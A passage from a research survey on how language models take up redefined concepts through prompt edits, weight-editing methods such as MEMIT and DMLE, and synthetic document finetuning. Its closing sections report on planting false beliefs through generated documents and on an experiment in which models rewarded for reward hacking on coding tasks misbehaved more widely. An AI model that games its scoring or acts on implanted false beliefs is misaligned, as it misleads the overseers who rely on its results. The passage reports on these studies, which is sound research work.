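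Models should not always adopt the new definition. In one version of the prompt, Wu and colleagues told the models to ignore any newly created rule, but 60% of translations still used the new meaning. GPT-5.5 used it in 29% of cases, and in none when it could reason before answering, though it still followed the definition almost every time under the other instructions. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen3 models (2025), which then used the new meaning nearly always, even when told to ignore it.

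Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered adoption from 75% to 57%. The drop was larger for sentences that suited the old meaning (64% to 39%) than for those that suited the new one (86% to 75%). This seems sensible, since the sentence should matter more when the definition is less certain. It also shows an advantage of prompt edits, which can indicate how certain a definition is and where it applies, while the target of a weight edit usually contains only the definition.

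Repeating the definition was less useful than placing it well. Five copies in a row gave an adoption rate of 72%, slightly lower than the rate for a single copy. One copy before the task and another after the sentence gave 87%.

Translation only requires swapping one word for another, though. A model can write "apple" without inferring that the thing grows on trees, so a rate of 75% or 80% does not measure how often models would reason correctly about instances.

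### Sentences that undo a definition

Text between a definition and a question can change how a model applies the definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (October 2026), Goworek and Dubossarsky studied this in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (2024). They took all 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words and told the model to interpret one word of each pair as if it were the other. They recorded which word the model would use to complete a sentence.

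Suppose the instruction is to interpret "letter" as "mouse", and the sentence to complete is "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across all word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%. The researchers then added another sentence before the completion, without explaining its purpose.

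| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | The model goes back to preferring "mouse" |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | The preference for "mouse" weakens |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | The preference switches from "mouse" to "letter" |

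The inserted sentences had little effect without an instruction. After an instruction, a single inserted sentence could reverse the instruction's effect, and the sentence in the second row was ordinary English.

The second row may not be a failure. The instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" concerns interpretation, so someone who obeyed it could still write "mouse" when they meant a mouse. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their test measures which word the model produces, which is only indirect evidence of how it interprets the other word. The fourth row is more clearly a failure, because the model follows an inserted sentence that implies the opposite of the instruction. The study covers only one model, which answered without reasoning first, so it can't show how common this is. But it suggests a risk for prompt edits in long documents, where a redefined word may also appear in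 its old sense.

### When the definition is missing

Outside experiments, new definitions often come from documents. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names on an attached list. A separate reporting clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer when someone uses the Trademarks without permission. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether this duty extends to a similar name that is not on the list. This is an instance question like the one about Victoria University Press, since the answer depends on whether a particular thing still falls under a word whose definition has changed. The model answered wrongly when it was given only the reporting clause and correctly when it was also given the definition.

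To control what the models could know beforehand, the researchers also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were made-up words, and some kept their usual meanings. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer out of four when it was given no definition.

| | Common word, new meaning | Invented word | Usual meaning |
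|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2% | 25.3% | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.5% | 12.7% | 4.2% |

The models did worse with familiar words than with unknown ones, presumably because a familiar word supplied a plausible wrong answer. When the models could read a short explanation based on the source, their overall error rates fell from 28.5% to 2.9% and from 18.2% to 1.8%. They may have achieved part of this improvement by matching words in the explanation with words in the answers. But on 180 questions that the researchers' check did not flag for such overlap, the source definition still raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%. These results are much stronger evidence than those from Redefine that current models can apply a definition to a case.

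The results for contracts are less consistent. On 1,500 questions, definitions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. They corrected 163 of its 320 errors but changed 83 correct answers to wrong ones. In a separate set of 671 contract questions, the original definitions raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. The researchers drew up the two sets differently, and some answers in the first depend on exhibits or other clauses that the definition does not include. Some of the questions are also faulty. A language model drafted them. One of the researchers checked nine contract questions, mostly chosen because other models disagreed about them, and found that six were invalid or lacked enough support in the source.

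There was little sign in the models' answers or stated confidence that they needed a definition. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions about the invented vocabularies wrong, and on 93 of these it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. For common words with new meanings, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the invented vocabularies, asking it to write its own explanation of the term raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.8%, while giving it the source definition raised accuracy to 96.6%.

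### How MICE works

Niu and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt edit in RelEdit. The plain version only adds a definition line above each question. Their own method, MICE, stores the name and definition of every edited concept outside the model. A separate retrieval model converts each name into a vector, so a search can find the stored name closest to a query. MICE then answers a question in several steps.

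1. The language model picks out the concepts in the question. For "Whether Gender belong to the category Psychology?", these are "gender" and "psychology".
2. It writes its own definition of each one. For "gender", this might be "a binary classification based on biological sex".
3. The retrieval model finds the closest stored entry for each concept.
4. The language model checks whether the stored definition contradicts its own. If so, the stored one replaces it. The store has no entry for "psychology", so the closest match is irrelevant and the model keeps its own definition.
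5. The model receives both definitions along with the original question, and answers from them.

The comparison in step 4 limits an edit's effect on unrelated questions, whereas the plain version puts its line before every question. In GPT-2 XL (2019), the plain version changed more than half of the answers about members of unrelated concepts. MICE reduced this to about a third, and on Mistral 7B (2023) it left all such answers unchanged in the within-superclass edits. However, the experiments edited one concept at a time, so the store may have held only one entry. Finding the right definition among thousands would be harder.

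### Adding new instances without dropping old ones

MICE has the highest Portability for within-superclass edits on three of the four models, but on every model at least one weight edit has a higher Instance Change. Niu and colleagues nonetheless report that MICE obtains the best scores on their benchmark. The table gives Instance Change, Portability and $D$, which is the acceptance rate for new instances minus the rate for old ones. Taking the difference corrects for a tendency to answer "yes". The last column gives the highest $D$ of any weight edit.

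| Within-superclass edits | Plain prompt edit | MICE | Best weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 4.7 / 94.7 / −0.7 | 18.3 / 96.9 / +15.2 | −0.4 |
| GPT-J (2021) | 0.4 / 95.6 / −4.0 | 17.4 / 97.7 / +15.1 | −9.7 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 6.9 / 38.5 / −54.6 | 18.3 / 45.6 / −36.1 | −39.8 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 0.4 / 94.3 / −5.3 | 6.2 / 95.5 / +1.8 | −11.1 |

By this measure, MICE scores highest on all four models. But +15 is far below the +100 of a perfect edit, and on Llama 2 MICE leads ROME by less than four points. For across-superclass edits on Llama 2, MICE scores worse (−50.5) than ROME (−44.2) or MEMIT (−39.2). MICE's results for superclasses are similarly mixed.

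The improvement on GPT-J may not come from the new definition. The unedited model seems to have rejected 18.6% of the old instances, slightly more than the 17.4% it rejected with MICE. MICE's scores are also hard to compare exactly with the others. Unlike the other methods' scores, most of them don't correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 452, so Niu and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used a different number of questions.

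When a plain prompt edit gave Mistral the new definition, it accepted 94% of the new instances and more than 99% of the old ones. The fine-tuned version, which had barely changed, accepted about half of the new instances and all the old ones. The prompted model also kept 95% of its answers about unrelated concepts, so the definition does seem to have taught it something about the new instances but did not lead the model to exclude the old ones.

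The model may take the line as adding a second sense to "island", so that Saba Island and a football player both count as islands. If so, Instance Change counts a defensible answer as a failure. Adding "and the old meaning no longer applies" to the line would be an easy test of this. Alternatively, repeating the name "island" may simply make "yes" more likely. The same may have happened in GPT-2 XL, where the definition affected answers about the edited concept very differently from answers about unrelated ones.

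Larger models did not consistently do better in these tests. $D$ is negative for plain within-superclass prompt edits on all ten models that Niu and colleagues tested. It improves slightly from Llama 2 7B (−54.6) to 13B (−50.0), but worsens from Baichuan2 7B (−22.3) to 13B (−34.7), and from Qwen2 0.5B (−2.9) to 7B (−30.3). The newest of these models dates from 2024. The results for contracts and invented vocabularies suggest that a current frontier model would do much better on RelEdit's questions, especially if the prompt made clear that the new definition replaced the old one.

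### What a prompt edit leaves unchanged

Prompt edits have strong practical advantages. Anyone can reverse one by deleting a line, and they work on closed models, whose weights outsiders can't change. They need no training and leave the weights alone, so damage can't build up as it did with ROME, which had badly damaged Llama 2 after 100 edits in sequence. The best models can also reason with a definition in the prompt, while the evidence that weight edits produce such reasoning is weak.

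The main objection is that the prompt doesn't change the model itself. Without the definition, GPT-6 Astra returns to the ordinary meaning almost every time. How serious this is depends on the purpose. A contract's definition of "Trademarks" should apply only to that contract, so a permanent change to the model would be a mistake. After a general change such as the 2006 redefinition of "planet", every relevant prompt would have to include the new definition for as long as the model stayed in use.

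Retrieval is therefore the weak point. In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, only 29% to 44% of searches returned the relevant definition, and the models' confidence did not reliably show when it was missing. Looking up terms by name, as MICE does, partly solves this problem. On 1,200 contract questions, adding the definition of every defined term the system detected raised accuracy from 82.1% to 88.2%. Retrieving too much is also a problem, because most of the models in the translation study used an unwanted definition even when the prompt told them to ignore it.

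Some questions also depend on a concept without naming it. For example, the answer to "Are Pluto and Mars the same kind of object?" depends on the definition of "planet". MICE would look up "Pluto" and "Mars", but it would not retrieve the new definition unless the model also generated a query for "planet".

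## Training and editing methods meant to make a change spread

A bare definition edit gives a model one sentence about one name. Several groups have tried to make the change reach further by adding more statements, training the editing method on follow-up questions, editing different layers for different kinds of question, or training the model on thousands of documents. Only two of these attempts used definition edits. The others changed facts, formulas or broader claims, so they are only indirect evidence of what works for definitions.

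### What a list for "planet" would need

Suppose an editor wants a model trained on text from before 2006 to adopt the new definition of "planet". The bare edit supplies the three conditions. The editor could add these statements:

- Pluto is not a planet.
- Pluto, Eris and Ceres are dwarf planets, and a dwarf planet is not a planet.
- The Solar System has eight planets.
- The outermost planet is Neptune and the smallest is Mercury.
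- Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune are still planets.

The last statement guards against a model that learns to answer "no" whenever it sees the word "planet".

This list names everything in the Solar System that currently counts as a planet, but it can't name everything that doesn't, because astronomers have catalogued more than a million asteroids and keep finding bodies beyond Neptune. A question may also describe a body without naming it, such as whether a round object that orbits the Sun among thousands of others of similar size is a planet. Answering that requires the definition rather than a list of names. The list also doesn't cover questions that use the concept in passing, such as which planet has the longest year. Listing is even harder for a concept like "publisher", which covers thousands of companies, including any founded in the future.

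Training on a list of consequences can teach a model those consequences, but the edit has spread only if the model also gets unlisted ones right. Interpreting a test therefore requires knowing whether the consequences it covers also appeared in the training.

### Adding consequences as further edits

Niu and colleagues tried adding a short list to each of RelEdit's definition edits. To make the list, they gave the model the new definition, had it guess which concept the definition normally belongs to, and had it name some instances of that concept. For the edit that redefines "island" as "athlete who plays American football", the model should name football players. They then used MEMIT to write the definition and three or five additions into Llama 2 7B (2023) in one batch.

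Instance Change and Portability both rose, especially for across-superclass edits, and five additions worked slightly better than three. Alignment Compare, which tests whether the redefined concept shares a superclass with the concept whose definition it took, fell slightly. Niu and colleagues don't discuss how the additions affected answers about unrelated concepts.

The higher Portability is weak evidence of spread, because that test uses the same kind of instance as the additions. Niu and colleagues don't mention removing test instances from the generated lists, so the edits may have included some of the tested answers. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the higher Instance Change, since the additions name only new members. That increase may mean that the model learned more of the new meaning, or that several edits disturb the concept's name more than a single edit does.

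In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) used logical rules to find the additional edits. They searched the public database Wikidata for chains of relations that often lead to the same answer as a single relation, and found 3,120 candidate rules. They then asked the language model how generally each rule holds and kept about 180. In their example, an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. One rule is that a person's mother is the father's spouse, so ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the answer is Mary, it makes two edits, one making Carol Alice's father and one making Mary her mother.

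Dong and colleagues tested facts rather than definitions. On questions that follow from an edit by a logical rule, the additions raised MEMIT's accuracy on Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024) from 18.6% to 58.7%. But the method turns likely test answers into edits, so this gain mostly reflects how well the rules predict the test questions. On questions that combine the edited fact with another fact, which the additions target less directly, accuracy rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%.

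Dong and colleagues also looked at only the questions whose intermediate facts the model already knew. MEMIT without additions still scored just 19.3% on these, so missing knowledge was not the main reason bare edits failed.

The additions did not lower MEMIT's accuracy on facts that should have stayed the same, but they cut its reliability from 99.8% to 90.0%. The reason matters for definitions. MEMIT finds its key from the subject's name, so two edits about Alice require one key $k$ to return two different values, $v_1$ and $v_2$. MEMIT minimizes the squared error, and if we ignore the older pairs in the matrix, the best output $u = \hat{W}k$ is

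$$\arg\min_u \big(\lVert u - v_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert u - v_2 \rVert^2\big) = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}.$$

Averaging the values for two edits to the same subject may produce neither answer. The list of statements for "planet" would have this problem, because several of them are about planets in general and would share one key with the definition. A variant of MEMIT that finds one joint value for all edits to the same subject reached a reliability of 98.2%.

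Other drawbacks appear as the edits accumulate. After batches of 100 edits with fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 1.5B (2024) correctly answered 11.6% of one set of questions about unaffected facts, compared with 24.4% without the additions. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as the set of rules expands.

Family relations also suit ChainEdit unusually well, because each rule leads to a few specific people. For a new definition of "planet", the corresponding rule would be that any body that fails the new conditions is no longer a planet. To apply that rule, ChainEdit would have to query the model about every candidate body, which is the same listing problem.

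### Training the editor on follow-up questions

MEND's second network learns to turn a raw fine-tuning gradient into a better update, and its training rewards correct answers to paraphrases. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, rewarded correct answers to follow-up questions instead. For a fact with follow-up questions $q_1, \dots, q_P$ and answers $a_1, \dots, a_P$, the second network learns to minimize

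$$-\frac{c}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\theta_e}(a_i \mid q_i) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

The first term is small when the edited model answers the follow-up questions correctly. The second penalizes changes to its output for an unrelated prompt $x_{\text{loc}}$, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. After this training, the network needs only the new fact to make an edit.

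PropMEND's main test uses invented stories about real things. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, lived in South Korea and retired to China. A follow-up question asks for the currency of the country where he was born. The test stories were new, but the countries and the kinds of question could have appeared in the second network's training, so Liu and colleagues also made versions in which the countries, the kinds of question, or both were new. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5 1.5B, in percent.

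| Real things and relations in the questions | Unedited | PropMEND | Story in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 8.0 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| New things | 6.8 | 34.7 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 33.3 | 58.6 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 17.7 | 51.9 |

PropMEND does as well as the prompt when the questions resemble those in its training, but much worse when they don't. Scaling up doesn't seem to solve this. With a second network about 20 times larger and 30,000 training stories instead of 4,000, accuracy rose to 98.5% in the first row but only to 17.8% in the last.

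The loss of locality follows a similar pattern. Edits should not affect answers to direct questions, such as what the currency of the United States is. Accuracy on these questions rose slightly when everything was familiar, but fell from 89.9% to 83.0% for new things and from 91.1% to 85.8% when both were new. The second network is also about as large as the model it edits. In early trials, PropMEND tended to make long answers worse.

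On more ordinary factual edits, PropMEND raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 9.2% to 22.4% on questions whose answers did not appear in the edited fact. The next-best weight-editing method reached 12.7%. But accuracy also rose from 27.7% to 35.4% on comparable questions whose answers should not have changed, so part of the improvement may come from practice with this type of question.

The choice of training questions made the largest difference. In a version of PropMEND that edits fewer layers, training on paraphrases instead of follow-up questions cut accuracy in the most familiar setting from 56.7% to 10.6%. This may explain MEND's poor results on RelEdit, where Llama 2 reproduced the new definitions well but apparently hardly changed its answers about instances. Niu and colleagues trained MEND's second network on a separate set of concept edits, and if they used the original training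 method, it rewarded correct answers to paraphrases.

No one appears to have trained such a network on questions about the instances of redefined concepts. These questions would use the same familiar form with new concepts and instances, which resembles the second row of the table. But each new definition also gives the model a new condition to check, so the last row may be the better guide.

### Retraining the edited layers

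The other method tested on definition edits is layered distillation (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Hierarchical Knowledge Editing for LLMs*). After ROME or MEMIT has changed some layers, this method updates them again to preserve what the original model had learned about instances and concepts. Its loss is the mean squared difference between the original and edited versions of those layers.

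The paper is unclear about what this means for an old instance. Its example redefines "feline" as a winged animal. A tiger has no wings, so the paper concludes that people would no longer count it as a feline, but it also wants the edit to preserve the original model's knowledge that tigers are felines. These aims are compatible if the tiger fits the old concept and not the new one. But the paper's score, Instance Retention, tests only whether the tiger leaves the new one:

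$$IR = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\Big[G(i, C^*) + \big|H(i, C) - H(i, C^*)\big|\Big]$$

Here $G$ is 1 if the edited model still accepts instance $i$, and $H$ is 1 if a model can't decide. Despite its name, the score rises when the model drops old instances.

In tests on ConceptEdit with GPT-2 XL (2019) and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama (2024), layered distillation raised ROME's score by three to six points and MEMIT's by about two or three. For within-superclass ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, for example, the score rose from 21.8% to 25.1%. Reliability fell by up to 2.5 points and locality by less than one.

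The extra update used no questions about instances, so the model can't have memorized the tested answers. But it is unclear why pulling a layer back towards its original state would make a model reject more old instances. No test checked whether the model accepts new instances, so the gain could be another sign of a disturbed name.

### Editing each form of a rule in its own layers

Zhou, Ren and colleagues, in *RuleEdit*, propose editing general rules because editing instances one at a time makes many redundant changes and can degrade the model. Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE) goes further and edits several forms of the same rule in different layers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested it on false versions of 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule has a formula, a description and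 a worked instance. In one edit, the formula for the geometric mean of $a$ and $b$ changes from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$, the description becomes "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers", and the instance gives the geometric mean of 16 and 9 as 5.

To choose the layers, the researchers used causal tracing, adding noise to the name of the rule and then restoring one layer at a time. In GPT-J (2021), recovery of the correct answer peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and at layers 13 to 15 for instances. Two Qwen models and Llama 3 8B showed the same order. This evidence is much broader than the traces of "publisher" and "school" in Llama 2, although the 1,000 prompts for each form are 200 prompts repeated five times. But the instance prompts require a numerical answer, so their later peak may reflect arithmetic rather than a separate store for instances.

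DMLE then solves two problems of the kind that MEMIT solves. With $k$ and $v$ for the keys and values of the formula ($f$), description ($d$) and instance ($i$), it finds

$$W_{fd} = \arg\min_{\hat{W}} \Big(\sum \lVert \hat{W}k_f - v_f \rVert^2 + \sum \lVert \hat{W}k_d - v_d \rVert^2\Big), \qquad W_i = \arg\min_{\hat{W}} \sum \lVert \hat{W}k_i - v_i \rVert^2.$$

It applies the first solution to the early layers and the second to the middle ones.

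The paper reports that, averaged over four models, DMLE beat the best competing method by 13.9 points on applying the new rule to new numbers and by 50.2 points on "rule understanding", which tests whether all the forms agree. The larger figure is misleading because ROME and MEMIT edited only one form at a time, while DMLE received all three. In the paper's example, the test prompt for rule understanding is identical to the description prompt that DMLE had edited.

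A variant that edits all three forms in the same layers is a fairer comparison. The table gives accuracy on new numbers, then rule understanding, both in percent.

| Method | Qwen2 7B (2024) | Llama 3 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 39.9 / 19.6 | 26.6 / 12.4 |
| All three forms, same layers | 50.6 / 82.5 | 35.5 / 42.3 |
| DMLE | 64.6 / 87.6 | 41.2 / 45.9 |

Nearly all the improvement in rule understanding comes from supplying the three forms. DMLE's choice of layers matters more for new numbers, where it adds 14 points on Qwen2 and about six on Llama 3. This suggests that the location of an edit can affect how far it spreads.

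Even this gain may include some memorization. The edited instance for the geometric mean uses 16 and 9, while the test uses 12 and 13, and under the false rule the answer to both is 5. A model that only learned to answer "5" would pass. In the paper's other example, about refraction, the edited GPT-J gave the correct answer of 0.2, but the paper doesn't include the instance used for that edit. Removing every test item that shares an answer with its edited instance would show whether memorization contributed to the gain.

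DMLE's locality was between 34% and 52%, slightly to moderately better than MEMIT's but still poor. When asked for the formula for the arithmetic mean, the edited GPT-J began its answer with "The geometric mean".

Some of these rules are definitions, such as the formula for the geometric mean, which covers more cases than any list could. A question about the geometric mean of 12 and 13 gives the model everything it needs except the rule, but to decide whether Victoria University Press is a very tall building, a model also has to recall what the press is. DMLE's results are therefore most relevant to questions that describe a case in full, such as the one about a round body with thousands of neighbours. For a concept like "publisher", an editor could try putting the definition in the early layers and a few instances in the middle ones, then test instances that the edit left out.

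### Training on documents that assume the change

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on a large body of text instead of an edited sentence. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the new claim is true. A language model uses this description to write about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, papers and other documents, averaging 500 tokens each. The researchers then train the target model on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The description supplies some of the context that an edited sentence alone lacks. For instance, a description of a world with a different law of gravity can specify whether the length of the year changes too.

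They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (2024), one at a time. Most were particular facts or technical details, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The claim closest to a general principle was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They did not test edits to definitions or categories.

For most claims, the trained model used the false information in tasks that never mentioned it. For example, it could draw on the higher oven temperature when asked about safety procedures in commercial bakeries. It also usually kept its position when another model argued against it. AlphaEdit, the relative of MEMIT used in KnowledgeSmith, did badly on the same claims. The researchers gave it a separate edit for every clause of the description, and writing more versions of each edit did not consistently improve the results.

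With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making them more varied hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers about indirect consequences. Training on paraphrases of the original description spread the change least. A definition edit could therefore score well on paraphrases of "The definition of publisher is" without spreading to indirect consequences.

Some of the tested consequences may have appeared in the documents, since the descriptions included possible implications. The estimates several steps removed from the claim are less likely to have appeared there. For instance, the model with the false law of gravity applied that law when estimating the chance of finding planets around other stars.

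The method also has limits. The same model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text. The method generally worked less well on claims to which the original model assigned a lower probability. This suggests that it would probably work poorly for most of ConceptEdit's random definitions and better for realistic changes, such as the new definition of "planet".

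Models trained without the web text and a fixed tag at the start of each synthetic document also brought up the implanted claim in unrelated answers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or adding more unrelated text reduces this bias, but also affects how well the model adopts the false claim.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a variant that lets the prompt control the change. It trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact in the prompt each time. This worked better than stating the fact to an untrained model, but the model gave up the belief more easily under pushback than it did after ordinary document training. The method might suit definitions that should apply only in certain contexts, such as those in contracts.

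Redefining "planet" this way would take textbook chapters, museum labels, quizzes and reports of new discoveries, all written as if the 2006 definition were long settled. Current models learned the real change from similar text. Researchers could test whether a model had learned the definition or only its best-known results by leaving certain bodies out of the documents, then asking the model about those bodies and about invented ones.

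Such a test should also check whether the old classification still affects what the model learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a similar experiment on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that treated reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate.

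They then rewarded the model for cheating on coding problems. Models that learn to cheat this way often start behaving badly in unrelated situations, apparently because they associate cheating with bad behaviour in general. Models trained on the documents misbehaved more, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without them. This suggests that the documents did not break the association. Stating in the prompt during this training that the cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

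After training on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training can add new associations predictably but struggles to override old ones. The result resembles what happened when Mistral was given a new definition of "island", although that experiment concerned the meaning of a word rather than whether an action is acceptable. Mistral accepted nearly all the football players as islands but still accepted nearly all the actual islands.
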